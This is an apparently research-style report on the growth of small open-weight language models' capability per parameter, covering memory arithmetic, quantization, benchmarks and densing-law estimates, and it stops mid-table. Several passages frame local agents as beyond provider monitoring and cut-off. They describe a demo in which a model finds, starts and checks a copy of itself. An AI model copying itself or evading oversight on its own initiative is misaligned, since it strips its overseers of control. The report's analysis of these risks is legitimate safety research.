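# Growth in capability per parameter of small language models since 2023

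## What capability per parameter means and what fits on a household machine

A small language model is one that can run on a home computer. In practice that means a model with up to about 35 billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it responds to text. The largest models have a trillion or more. Since 2023 small models have improved a great deal on standard tests without getting larger. In August 2026 the software developer Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that a model with 27 billion parameters had come within a point of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion, on a widely used composite of tests.

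If small models keep improving like this, they may come to do what only large models could do before. This possibility is most important for agents, which pursue a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, without a human directing each step. Companies already offer small models for this purpose. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, in August 2026, betting that "not every AI agent needs a data centre behind it" (The Indian Express, 2026). No provider can monitor or cut off an agent running on somebody's laptop, so the progress of small models matters to safety researchers as well as hobbyists.

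### Parameters, tokens and experts

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce a token, it turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which combines them with its own parameters. The last layer produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf*, from PrismML, a company that compresses existing models, describes a typical case in which 24.8 billion of the 27.3 billion language parameters belong to 64 blocks of layers and the other 2.5 billion to the tables that translate between tokens and numbers.

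A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Closed models stay on their owners' servers, so nobody can run one at home, however small it is.

In a dense model, such as Muse Glimmer, every parameter is used to compute every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits part of each layer into many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing network picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, has 256 experts. The router picks eight for each token, and a ninth, shared expert always runs. The "35B" in the name is the total of 35 billion parameters, and "A3B" means that about 3 billion of them are active for any one token.

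Many recent small models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write a long chain of intermediate text before answering. Users of Muse Glimmer can choose among four strengths of reasoning but cannot switch it off, according to Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the documentation for the compressed version.

### What fits in memory

A model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit in fast memory, which on a desktop PC usually means the memory of the graphics card. The arithmetic is short:

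$$\text{memory in bytes} = \frac{\text{parameters} \times \text{bits per parameter}}{8}$$

Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, a 27B model needs 54 GB of memory, more than any consumer graphics card has. Quantization reduces this by storing each parameter in fewer bits, with some loss of quality. The table compares the formula's results with the sizes given in PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* and with the memory on three common sizes of graphics card.

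| Bits per parameter | By the formula | Actual size | 8 GB card | 24 GB card | 32 GB card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 GB | about 54 GB | no | no | no |
| 4 | 13.5 GB | 18 GB | no | yes | yes |
| 1.71 | 5.8 GB | 5.9 GB | barely | yes | yes |
| 1.125 | 3.8 GB | 3.9 GB | yes | yes | yes |

The 18 GB file in the 4-bit row works out at 5.3 bits per parameter because "4-bit" builds usually keep some sensitive layers at higher precision and store scaling factors for groups of parameters. The fractional bits in the lower rows come from scaling factors too. In the smallest version, each parameter is a plus or minus sign, which takes one bit, and each group of 128 parameters shares one 16-bit scaling factor, which adds 16/128 = 0.125 bits per parameter. The 1.71-bit version allows three values (minus one, zero and plus one) instead of two.

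The same calculation explains the ceiling of about 35 billion parameters. At 4.8 bits each, roughly what Muse Glimmer's smaller build uses, 35 billion parameters take up 21 GB, which leaves little room on a 24 GB card. A 7B model, a common small size in 2023, needs 14 GB at 16 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits.

The card also needs room for the context, which is the text the model is working with. For each token of context, the model stores intermediate results, called keys and values, to avoid recomputing them. In the published design of Meta's Muse Glimmer, one token takes 2 (a key and a value) × 2 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes, or 1,024 bytes, per layer at 16-bit precision. Of the 52 layers, 13 store this for the whole text and 39 only for the latest 2,048 tokens. At the full context of 131,072 tokens, the total is about 1.8 GB. If each of the 32 attention heads had its own keys and values, and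 every layer stored them for the whole text, the total would be about 112 GB. Agents accumulate long transcripts of commands and results, so such reductions in memory use do as much as quantization to make it possible to run agents on a home computer.

Phones have less memory available for a model than their specifications suggest. According to PrismML, an iPhone with 12 GB of memory leaves about 6 GB for a model and its context. Only the smallest version in the table can run within that limit.

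A mixture-of-experts model saves none of this memory. The 3 billion active parameters of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B would fit in 1.5 GB at four bits, but the machine has to hold all 35 billion, or 17.5 GB before overhead, because the router selects experts separately for each token. If it selected 8 of a layer's 256 experts uniformly at random, each expert would have a 31/32 chance of being unused for a given token, and only about 4% would still be unused after a hundred tokens. Real routers select less evenly, but a page of varied text still uses a large part of the model. Some software keeps experts in the computer's ordinary memory and loads them on demand, which is slower.

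Inkling 2 Mini, an open-weight model that Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, shows the same thing in a finished product. Only 3.4 billion of its 26.4 billion parameters are active, but the weights occupy about 20 GB and the developer asks for a Mac with at least 32 GB of memory, according to the Russian-language news report *20 ГБ и ноутбук* (2026).

A low active count does make a model faster, because the machine must read every active parameter from memory for each new token. Meta measured 74.9 tokens a second for its dense 16.8 GB build on an RTX 5090, a top gaming card with 32 GB of memory, before applying any acceleration techniques. At that rate the card reads about 1.26 trillion bytes a second.

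### Three kinds of efficiency

People call a model "efficient" in three different senses, and developers often improve one at the expense of another.

Capability per parameter is how much a model can do for its size. The higher it is, the more a model that fits on a household machine can do. One measure of it, capability density, compares a model's actual size with the size a reference model would need to get the same benchmark score.

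Capability per unit of training compute relates a model's capability to the computation used to train it. Training takes roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens arithmetic operations. A developer who trains a 7B model on ten times as much text uses ten times the compute and gets a better 7B model, though the same compute would usually have produced more capability in a larger one. The extra training therefore raises capability per parameter but lowers capability per unit of training compute. Estimates of "algorithmic progress" usually refer to training compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) follows this practice, so its estimates don't show how fast models of a fixed size improve.

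Capability per unit of computation at use takes into account the work needed for each answer, which affects how long a home user waits and how much electricity the machine uses. Each answer takes roughly 2 × active parameters × tokens operations, so reasoning mode adds computation by producing more tokens. In data from the research group Epoch AI, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 57.5% on a test of graduate-level science, and Phi 4 Reasoning Plus, a version of the same size that Microsoft had trained further to reason at length, scored 68.9%. Capability per parameter rose, but a model that writes ten times as many tokens before it answers does about ten times the computation, so capability per unit of computation may well have fallen. Some of the gain must also come from the extra training, and the two scores are not enough to separate that from the effect of longer answers. Long reasoning also uses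 up the context. Meta warns that Muse Glimmer returns no answer when it runs out of room, and an unwary tester then records a wrong answer.

Two models can match in size and score and still differ widely in what they cost to run. In Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), the testing firm gave Inkling 2 Mini and the dense Qwen3.8 27B the same overall score, 20. Inkling wrote about 38% more tokens to get there. It nonetheless needed about 2.8 times less computation by the firm's proxy, active parameters multiplied by tokens. (The published averages for output tokens alone would give a factor nearer 3.6.)

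Inkling's active parameters can also be counted in two ways. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) explains that the model is looped, meaning its middle layers run three times for every token. It has 3.4 billion active parameters, or 5.4 billion if the repeats are counted. Like reasoning mode, looping raises capability per parameter by using more computation when the model runs, but it adds no visible text. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук*, going from one pass to three in a research version of the model raised the length of task it could handle without written reasoning from 16 to 37 seconds.

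### What the benchmarks test

Claims about capability rest on benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A handful of them recur in the literature on small models:

- MMLU-Pro: multiple-choice questions, with up to ten options each, from 14 academic and professional subjects.
- GPQA Diamond: 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not easily yield the answer. This is the science test on which the two Phi models differ.
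- MATH: problems from school mathematics competitions, each with a short exact answer.
- SWE-bench Verified: 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, where the model must change the code so that the project's tests pass.
- Terminal-Bench: jobs at a command line, such as building or configuring software, with automatic tests of the end state.

Two composite indices combine many such tests. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis is a weighted average. Its version 5.0.1 draws on nine evaluations in four equally weighted groups (knowledge work, coding, science and general), including Terminal-Bench 4.0 but not MMLU-Pro or GPQA Diamond. The firm often changes how it calculates the index. With version 4.1 in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to agent tasks. These changes also shift the scale, so scores from different versions cannot be compared. Qwen3.8 27B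 scored 52 in August and 20 in November, although the model had not got worse.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids that problem by estimating how hard each test is. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind it, fitted the equation

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Here C is the capability of model m, D the difficulty of benchmark b, α a measure of how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The method can therefore compare models that never took the same test. The price is the assumption that one number describes a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say outright that this is not true and defend it as the simplest place to start. For small models the assumption is a delicate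 one, since the open question is whether their skills have risen together.

### Skills that a quiz does not measure

In this report, autonomy-relevant skills are those an agent needs to act for long periods without help: using tools, recovering from errors, setting up software, obtaining resources and copying itself. MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and MATH barely test them, because each question comes with everything the model needs, takes one answer and doesn't affect the next question. An agent has to find out what its situation is and then deal with the effects of its own earlier mistakes.

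Small differences in reliability also compound over many steps. If a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. The two models would score almost the same on a quiz of single-step questions. These completion rates assume that mistakes can't be repaired. An agent that notices and corrects its errors will do far better, but single-step questions don't measure that ability either.

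Quiz scores have some value as a guide. Ho and colleagues tested how well various scores predict a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Their combined index accounted for 85% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale) and GPQA Diamond alone for 75%. The median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%, but SWE-bench Verified, despite being a test of practical coding, predicted worse than guessing the average. These correlations come from small samples, mostly of frontier models (the most capable publicly available at their time), whose developers were improving everything at once. A small model tuned for particular tests may not follow the same pattern, and Epoch AI cautions that small open models are more likely to have been tuned this way.

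Among models of similar size, a higher score on one benchmark may not mean a higher score on another. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives scores for three models of 27 to 31 billion parameters. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, Gemma 4 31B scored 85.7%, Qwen3.6 27B 84.2% and Muse Glimmer 83.5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1 the gap between the best and worst was 17 points, with Qwen at 60.7% and Gemma last at 43.4%. Compression can also weaken some of a model's skills more than others. At 1.125 bits, PrismML's 27B model lost under 4 points in mathematics and 14 in tool use.

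Even a test with tools covers only part of what a model would need to act alone. Hugging Face also published a demonstration in which Muse Glimmer inspects a computer, finds or makes a compressed copy of itself, starts that copy and checks that it responds. Each of these steps uses a skill relevant to autonomy, but a person made the request and supplied the machine, access to it and a written eight-step procedure.

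## Benchmark scores at fixed sizes, 2023 to 2026

In October 2023, Mistral 7B answered 25% of the questions on MMLU-Pro correctly. In March 2026, a model with 9 billion parameters answered 82.5% correctly. Scores also rose at other sizes, on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The older figures in the table come from a compilation by Epoch AI, which runs to August 2025 and includes some numbers from developers' announcements. Qwen and Google DeepMind published the newer ones with their own models.

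| Size class | Model | Released | Reasoning mode | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4B | Qwen3-1.7B | Apr 2025 | on | 40.1 | 56.5 | Qwen |
| | Qwen3.5-2B | Mar 2026 | on | 51.6 | 66.5 | Qwen |
| | Qwen3-4B-2507 | mid-2025 | on | 65.8 | 74.0 | Qwen |
| | Qwen3.5-4B | Mar 2026 | on | 76.2 | 79.1 | Qwen |
| 7–9B | Mistral 7B | Oct 2023 | none | 18 | 25 | Epoch AI |
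| | Llama 3.1 8B | Jul 2024 | none | 26 | 48 | Epoch AI |
| | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | on | 61 | 74 | Epoch AI |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | Mar 2026 | on | 81.7 | 82.5 | Qwen |
| 12–14B | Phi-3 Medium | Apr 2024 | none | 33 | 54 | Epoch AI |
| | Phi-4 | Dec 2024 | none | 57.5 | 71 | Epoch AI |
| | Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | Apr 2025 | on | 68.9 | 76 | Epoch AI |
| | Gemma 4 12B | 2026 | on | 78.8 | 77.2 | Google DeepMind |
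| 27–32B | Gemma 2 27B | Jun 2024 | none | 36 | 57 | Epoch AI |
| | Gemma 3 27B | Mar 2025 | none | 43 | 67 | Epoch AI |
| | Gemma 4 31B | Apr 2026 | on | 84.3 | 85.2 | Google DeepMind |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | Apr 2026 | on | 87.8 | 86.2 | Qwen |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | Aug 2026 | on | 89.2 | – | Qwen |

The smallest size class covers only a year. Qwen labels the science score in the first three rows of that class "GPQA", which may mean the larger set from which the GPQA Diamond questions come.

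Models in the same class differ somewhat in size. Mistral 7B has 7.2 billion parameters, and Qwen3.5-9B is a third larger at 9.7 billion, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 9B*. But the extra size can't explain much of the gain, because Qwen3.5-4B is much smaller than Mistral 7B and scores more than 50 points higher on both tests.

A more serious distortion is that the rows mostly follow the best models of their time, and the best 8B models have improved faster than 8B models in general. Google's Gemma 4 E4B, released in April 2026, has 8 billion parameters despite its name. It scored 58.6% on GPQA Diamond and 69.4% on MMLU-Pro, less than DeepSeek's 8B model had scored ten months earlier.

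Other outliers score unusually high for their size. Wizwand's *Scientific Reasoning on GPQA Diamond (avg@3)*, a leaderboard that averages three attempts, lists Nanbeige4-3B-Thinking, from late 2025, at 82.2%. It lists Qwen3's 32B model, which is seven months older and ten times the size, at 68.7%.

### Reading the scores

GPQA Diamond offers four options per question, so a model that guesses will get about 25%. Mistral 7B scored lower than that, perhaps because it often failed to answer in the required form, and Llama 3.1 8B did no better than chance. The test was too hard to show progress at this size in 2023 and 2024. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options, so guessing earns a lower score, and results on it nearly doubled from Mistral 7B to Llama 3.1 8B. Between Meta's release of Llama 3 8B in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 8B in July, the GPQA Diamond score fell from 30% to 26%, while the MMLU-Pro score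 rose from 41% to 48%.

By 2026 the problem was at the other end of the scale, where scores were flattening more because of the tests than because of the models. Qwen's 27B models scored 85.5% on GPQA Diamond with version 3.5, 87.8% with 3.6 and 89.2% with 3.8. The last gain was three questions out of 198. MMLU-Pro scores changed by a tenth of a point between the first two versions, and Qwen gave no MMLU-Pro score for the third. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, the score rose from 24.0% with 3.6 to 30.8% with 3.8.

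Testers also report different scores for the same model. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen reported 87.8% for Qwen3.6-27B, while NVIDIA measured 86.0% with the model at 8 bits per parameter, and Artificial Analysis got 84.2%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B scores 62% in Epoch AI's compilation and 71.5% in Qwen's. That model has several levels of reasoning effort, and the two figures probably belong to different levels. The developer's score is not always the highest. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports 90.5% for that model, slightly above Qwen's own figure.

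Chance also affects the scores. On 198 questions, a model with a true accuracy of 85% can score anywhere from about 80% to 90%, so differences of three or four points between rows mean little. But none of this comes close to explaining gains of 40 or 60 points. Leaked test questions might explain some of those gains, and an independent tester using the same questions would not detect the leak.

### Four families of small models

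Microsoft started the Phi series in 2023 with a 1.3-billion-parameter model, to test whether carefully chosen and synthetic training text could make up for small size. Phi-3-mini followed in April 2024 with 3.8 billion parameters. Microsoft claimed that it rivalled GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and was small enough to run on a phone. Phi-4 scored 24.5 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Phi-3 Medium, which also has 14 billion parameters. This is the largest gain in the table between two models without a reasoning mode.

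It is less clear whether users noticed these gains. Epoch AI's compilation also includes ratings from LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Gemma 3 27B scored 14.5 points below Phi-4 on GPQA Diamond, but its LMArena rating was higher, at 1,363 against 1,258. A gap of that size means voters would prefer Gemma's answer in about 65% of direct comparisons. Gemma 3 is the larger model, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that Microsoft's training recipe for Phi-4 improved its exam answers more than its conversation.

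After its two 8B Llama models of 2024, Meta released Llama 3.2 in September of that year, with versions of 1 and 3 billion parameters for phones. Meta made these by cutting down a larger Llama model and training the result on the output probabilities of larger ones. It offered them for simple tasks such as summarizing and rewriting text on the device. According to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models*, Llama was the most prominent open family until DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Qwen had taken its place by the end of that year.

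Google's Gemma series began in February 2024 at 2B and 7B and reached 27B with Gemma 2 that June. Gemma 3 came in sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, none with a reasoning mode, while every Gemma 4 model has one. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4* (2026) reports that, on the version of its index then in use, the largest model rose from 10 to 39 points between generations and the E4B from 6 to 19. The "E" stands for "effective" parameters, a count that excludes some of the total. The E2B, which Google presents as a phone model, has 5.1 billion parameters in all. With reasoning on, it matched Gemma 3 27B on GPQA Diamond (43.4% against 42.4%) but scored well below it on MMLU-Pro (60.0% against 67.6%).

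Alibaba's Qwen series has the longest run of comparable sizes. Qwen2.5 appeared in September 2024, and Qwen3 followed in April 2025 with a reasoning mode that users could switch on or off. Alibaba compared Qwen3 with larger models. According to *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*, the 4B model was competitive on many tests with Gemma 3 27B and with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Qwen3.5 followed in February and March 2026 with eight open-weight models. The Decoder's *Alibaba's open Qwen 3.5 takes aim at GPT-5 mini* reported that the 35B-A3B version beat Qwen3-235B-A22B, a previous-generation model nearly seven times its size. Its leads on the two tests in the table were small, at 84.2% to 81.1% and 85.3% to 84.4%, by Qwen's own figures.

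Claims that a small model outperforms a much larger one depend on the choice of test. *Alibaba's latest flagship models are open-weights MoE performers* highlights a small Qwen3.5 model that outperforms an OpenAI model ten times its size. In Qwen's documentation, the 9B model scores higher than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B on two question-answering tests, GPQA Diamond (81.7% against 80.1%) and MMLU-Pro (82.5% against 80.8%), but lower on LiveCodeBench, a competitive programming test (65.6% against 82.7%).

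Two more 27B models followed, Qwen3.6 in April and Qwen3.8 in August 2026. On December 4, 2026, Alibaba began the next generation with Qwen4-35B-A3B, which TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes as a model for local use, coding and long contexts. It scored 25 on Artificial Analysis' current index, five points above Qwen3.8-27B, according to the Chinese news report 智东西's *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026). It also beat Ling-3.2-air, which has 124 billion parameters and scored 23. The report's headline says the model runs in 18 GB of memory, which works out at about four bits per parameter.

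### Gains with and without reasoning mode

The biggest jumps in the table occur where a model with a reasoning mode follows one without. At 7–9B, the GPQA Diamond score rose by 8 points in the nine months before July 2024 and by 35 in the ten months after. (EXAONE-Deep-7.8B, a reasoning model from LG, had scored a similar 62.6% two months before the DeepSeek model in the table.) From Gemma 3 27B to Gemma 4 31B, the GPQA Diamond score rose by 41 points. The pattern is weaker on MMLU-Pro, where the 7–9B class gained 23 points before reasoning mode arrived and 26 when it did.

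New models differ from old ones in more than the length of their answers, so comparing models of the same size and about the same age with and without reasoning is a better way to isolate the effect of answer length. The last row below uses Artificial Analysis measurements republished by the comparison website Design for Online. The results with reasoning off are from its page *Qwen3.6 27B (Non-reasoning)*, and those with reasoning on are from its page *Qwen*.

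| Without reasoning | With reasoning | Size | GPQA Diamond (%) | MMLU-Pro (%) | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32B | 47 → 62 | 70 → 74 | Epoch AI |
| Phi-4 | Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 14B | 57.5 → 68.9 | 71 → 76 | Epoch AI |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Magistral Small | 24B | 51 → 64 | 68 → 75 | Epoch AI |
| Qwen3-1.7B | same model | 1.7B | – | 40.2 → 56.5 | Qwen |
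| Qwen3.5-2B | same model | 2B | – | 55.3 → 66.5 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.6-27B | same model | 27B | 82.9 → 84.2 | – | Design for Online |

The gains in the first three rows, which include the effect of further training, are large on science questions and modest on MMLU-Pro, where more of the questions require knowing a fact that longer reasoning doesn't supply. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early experimental reasoning model from Alibaba (November 2024), scored 9 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B on GPQA Diamond but 5 points lower on MMLU-Pro.

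Both generations of Qwen models with about 2 billion parameters have scores with reasoning mode on and off, so the gain can be split between reasoning mode and the new generation. The MMLU-Pro score rose by 26.3 points from Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning to Qwen3.5-2B with it. If reasoning is turned on first, it adds 16.3 points and the new generation adds 10.0. In the opposite order, the new generation adds 15.1 points and reasoning adds 11.2. Reasoning mode therefore contributed between 43% and 62% of the gain, depending on the order.

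The same calculation is much less conclusive at around 30 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond without reasoning in 2024, and Qwen3.6-27B scored 84.2% with reasoning in 2026, a gain of 37.2 points. The estimated effect of reasoning is 15 points using the 2024–25 pair but only 1.3 points using the 2026 model. With reasoning off, Qwen3.6-27B scored almost twice as high as Gemma 3 27B had a year earlier, which at first seems like strong evidence that longer answers matter little.

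There are two reasons to doubt that. A model that already gets 83% directly has little room to improve, and the switch still made a large difference to the same model on tests with more room. Its score rose from 13.6% to 21.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 37.1 to 45.8 on the Artificial Analysis index.

The other is that "off" does not mean a short answer. A model can still work through a problem in the visible part of its reply, and a model whose developer has trained it to reason at length may well have learned to do so. Qwen3.8 27B wrote 37.5 million tokens to complete the Artificial Analysis index with its reasoning mode off. Here are its results at every setting, on version 5.0.2 of the index, which makes them incomparable with the scores from spring 2026:

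| Setting | Index score | Output tokens | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 10 | 37.5 million | 15.0 |
| Low | 16 | 77.3 million | 19.3 |
| Medium | 18 | 89.3 million | 23.1 |
| Highest | 20 | 128 million | 27.9 |

The parameters are identical in all four rows, so the difference between scores of 10 and 20 comes entirely from computation at the time of use. Doubling the score took 3.4 times as many tokens, and most of the gain came from the first doubling of length.

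Even comparisons between two reasoning models do not hold answer length constant. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) compared the Qwen3.5 models with their predecessors of about the same size, all with reasoning on. The 9B model scored 32 against 17 for an 8B model, and the 4B scored 27 against 18. At 2B the score rose only from an estimated 13 to 16, and at 0.8B from 6.5 to 9. All the new models generated far more text than the old ones. They used 230 to 390 million tokens to complete the index, while the larger Qwen3.5 27B used 98 million. On hosted servers, users of the 9B model waited 47 seconds for the first word of the answer with reasoning on and 2 seconds with it off.

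The 2B model generated the most text of the four, about 390 million tokens, and scored 16 on the composite, which includes agent tasks. With reasoning off it scored 14.7, according to Design for Online's *Qwen3.5 2B (Non-reasoning)* (2026). Reasoning therefore added little to this model's composite score, though it added 11 points on MMLU-Pro. At 27 billion parameters, reasoning raised the composite score more than the GPQA Diamond score. A small model evidently needs to be competent enough at a task before longer reasoning helps, and it can be competent enough for a quiz but not for a task with many steps.

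Some of the improvement at fixed size remains with reasoning off. Qwen3.5-2B scored 43.8% on GPQA Diamond in that mode, about the same as Gemma 3 27B, which came out a year earlier and has more than ten times as many parameters. Training has improved small models' direct answers, and reasoning mode has added to that improvement, but published scores can't cleanly separate the two effects when the models giving direct answers were also trained to reason.

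### A biology test outside the usual set

Every score so far comes from tests that developers know well and report at launch. At the biotechnology company Genentech, De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues (2026) tested successive Qwen models on a less familiar task in *AssayBench*. The benchmark's 1,920 entries come from CRISPR screens, experiments in which biologists alter thousands of genes, typically one per cell, and record which alterations change how the cells behave. In one screen, biologists looked for genes whose loss makes leukemia cells more vulnerable to a chemotherapy drug. The model reads a description of the experiment and ranks the 100 genes it predicts will have the strongest effect.

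The scoring rewards a list for putting genes with strong measured effects near the top. It then corrects for luck, because some experiments have so many relevant genes that a random list does fairly well:

$$\text{adjusted score}=\frac{\text{score of the list}-\text{expected score of a random list}}{1-\text{expected score of a random list}}$$

A random list gets 0 on average and a perfect one gets 1.

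To compare models over time, the team used Qwen models of about 8 billion parameters, the largest size Alibaba had released in every generation. Newer generations did better overall. The benchmark appeared in May 2026, after Qwen3.5, so Alibaba could not have tuned these models to it. This makes the result more persuasive than another GPQA Diamond score would be.

The study provides stronger evidence that small models improved than that they perform well. Its best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored only 0.157, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B scored 0.121 and Qwen3.5-2B scored 0.028. A rule that uses no language model and lists the genes that most often mattered in earlier experiments of the same type scored 0.133. Larger models in the Qwen3.5 family generally did better, so size still mattered despite the gains at 8B.

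Most of the experiments were public before the models were trained, and Gemini 3 Pro did better on those that other papers had cited more often, as one would expect if it had memorized some of the findings. De Brouwer and colleagues take the improvement across Qwen generations as a sign that memorization doesn't fully explain the results, but they acknowledge that newer 8B models may have been trained on more of the relevant literature. Longer answers could also have contributed to the improvement, since Qwen's models of this size gained a reasoning mode in 2025.

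## Fitted growth rates and the densing law

Scores at fixed sizes show that small models have improved, but they don't give a rate of growth per parameter. Calculating that rate requires knowing how many extra parameters a gain of, say, ten points on an exam is worth. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, developed a way to convert scores into parameter counts in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They concluded that the number of parameters a model needs for a given level of performance halves about every three months. They called this trend the densing law, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

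### From a score to a density

The method compares every model with one family of reference models. If a model with 4 billion parameters scores as well as a reference model with 12 billion would, it has 12 billion effective parameters and a capability density of 3.

The team therefore needed a curve that gives the reference family's score at any size. Models small enough to train in bulk mostly score no better than chance, so the team estimated the curve from their loss rather than directly from their scores. The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer together with working written by GPT-4o. It falls smoothly as models grow, even while the score is still at chance.

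To link size to loss, Xiao and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, on 10 to 60 tokens of text per parameter. The text came from the training data of MiniCPM-3-4B, one of the team's own small models. They then fitted

$$L=aN^{-\alpha}+bD^{-\beta}$$

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. More parameters reduce the first term and more text reduces the second.

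To link loss to score, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$S=\frac{c}{1+e^{-\gamma(L-l)}}+d$$

Here d is the score from guessing, c + d is the highest attainable score, l is the loss at the middle of the curve and γ is the curve's steepness. γ is negative because scores fall as loss rises. For this step the team used finished MiniCPM-3 models and snapshots from their training. They fitted the curve to models with fewer than 4 billion parameters and found that it also predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions.

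Running both formulas backwards turns a model's score into effective parameters, and dividing by its actual parameters gives the density:

$$\hat L=l-\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\left(\frac{c}{S-d}-1\right),\qquad \hat N=\left(\frac{\hat L-bD_0^{-\beta}}{a}\right)^{-1/\alpha},\qquad \rho=\frac{\hat N}{N}$$

The team set D₀ at one trillion tokens, so a model with a density of 1 performs as well as a reference model of the same size trained on one trillion tokens.

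The densing law is based on the densities of 29 open-weight models, starting with Meta's Llama 1 of February 2023. The scores came from five benchmarks: MMLU (the exam on which MMLU-Pro is based), a set of logic puzzles called BBH, MATH, and two sets of short programming exercises. All 29 were base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, so the law leaves out most of the effect of reasoning mode.

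Llama 1 had a density below 0.1, so a reference model a tenth of its size could match it. MiniCPM-3-4B and Google's Gemma-2-9B, both from 2024, reached about 3. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the rise to more and better training text. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

### The slope and the doubling time

The law itself is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the highest density reached by each date:

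$$\ln\rho_{\max}=At+B$$

With t in days since the release of Llama 1, the slope A came out at about 0.0073. Density doubles in the time it takes At to grow by ln 2, which is

$$T=\frac{\ln 2}{A}=\frac{0.693}{0.0073}\approx 95\text{ days}$$

or 3.1 months. The paper's headline figure of 3.3 months corresponds to a slope of 0.007, which it gives elsewhere.

Growth seems to have been slower before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Using only MMLU and going back to GPT-3, the team found a slope of 0.0048 (a doubling time of 144 days) before the release and 0.0073 after it. They attribute the increase to rising investment and to the spread of good open models that small research groups could build on. The earlier slope is less certain because most open models before Llama 1 got no meaningful score on the team's benchmarks, and near chance a small change in score produces a large change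 in effective parameters.

The journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025, covers more models and a longer period. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months, based on 51 models from February 2023 to April 2025. That is slightly longer than in the first version, though the first version includes the caveat that the choice of benchmarks and reference models affects the rate.

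The line explains 91% of the variation in the first version. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a series of records can only go up, and a straight line usually fits such a series fairly well.

### Compressed models are rarely denser

Xiao and colleagues compared five models made by pruning, which removes parts of a network, or distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, with the larger models they came from. Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its parent, Gemma-2-27B. Gemma-2-2B was less dense than the same parent, and three models that Meta and NVIDIA derived from Llama-3.1-8B were less dense than theirs. These results give little support to the idea that density grew because developers learned to shrink large models.

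A compressed model can be good for its size and still fail this test. If a developer halves a model's parameters and its effective parameters drop by more than half, its density falls. The team suspect that the developers did not train the compressed models for long enough. Five models from two families are too few to show whether compression generally raises density, but the results make it unlikely that compression alone drove the growth up to 2024.

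### A second estimate from a public leaderboard

In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) found nearly the same rate with a much simpler method. Puri, a researcher at RAND, downloaded the results of more than 5,000 open-weight models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks: BBH, MATH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, a test of following precise instructions (IFEval) and a test of reasoning about stories (MuSR). For each date, Puri took the models above a chosen average score and found the 25th percentile of their sizes.

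The model size needed for a mean score of 0.35 fell about tenfold in a year. A tenfold fall is log₂ 10 = 3.32 halvings, so the size halved about every 12 / 3.32 = 3.6 months.

| Estimate | Doubling or halving time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, before ChatGPT (MMLU only) | 4.7 months | 6 times |
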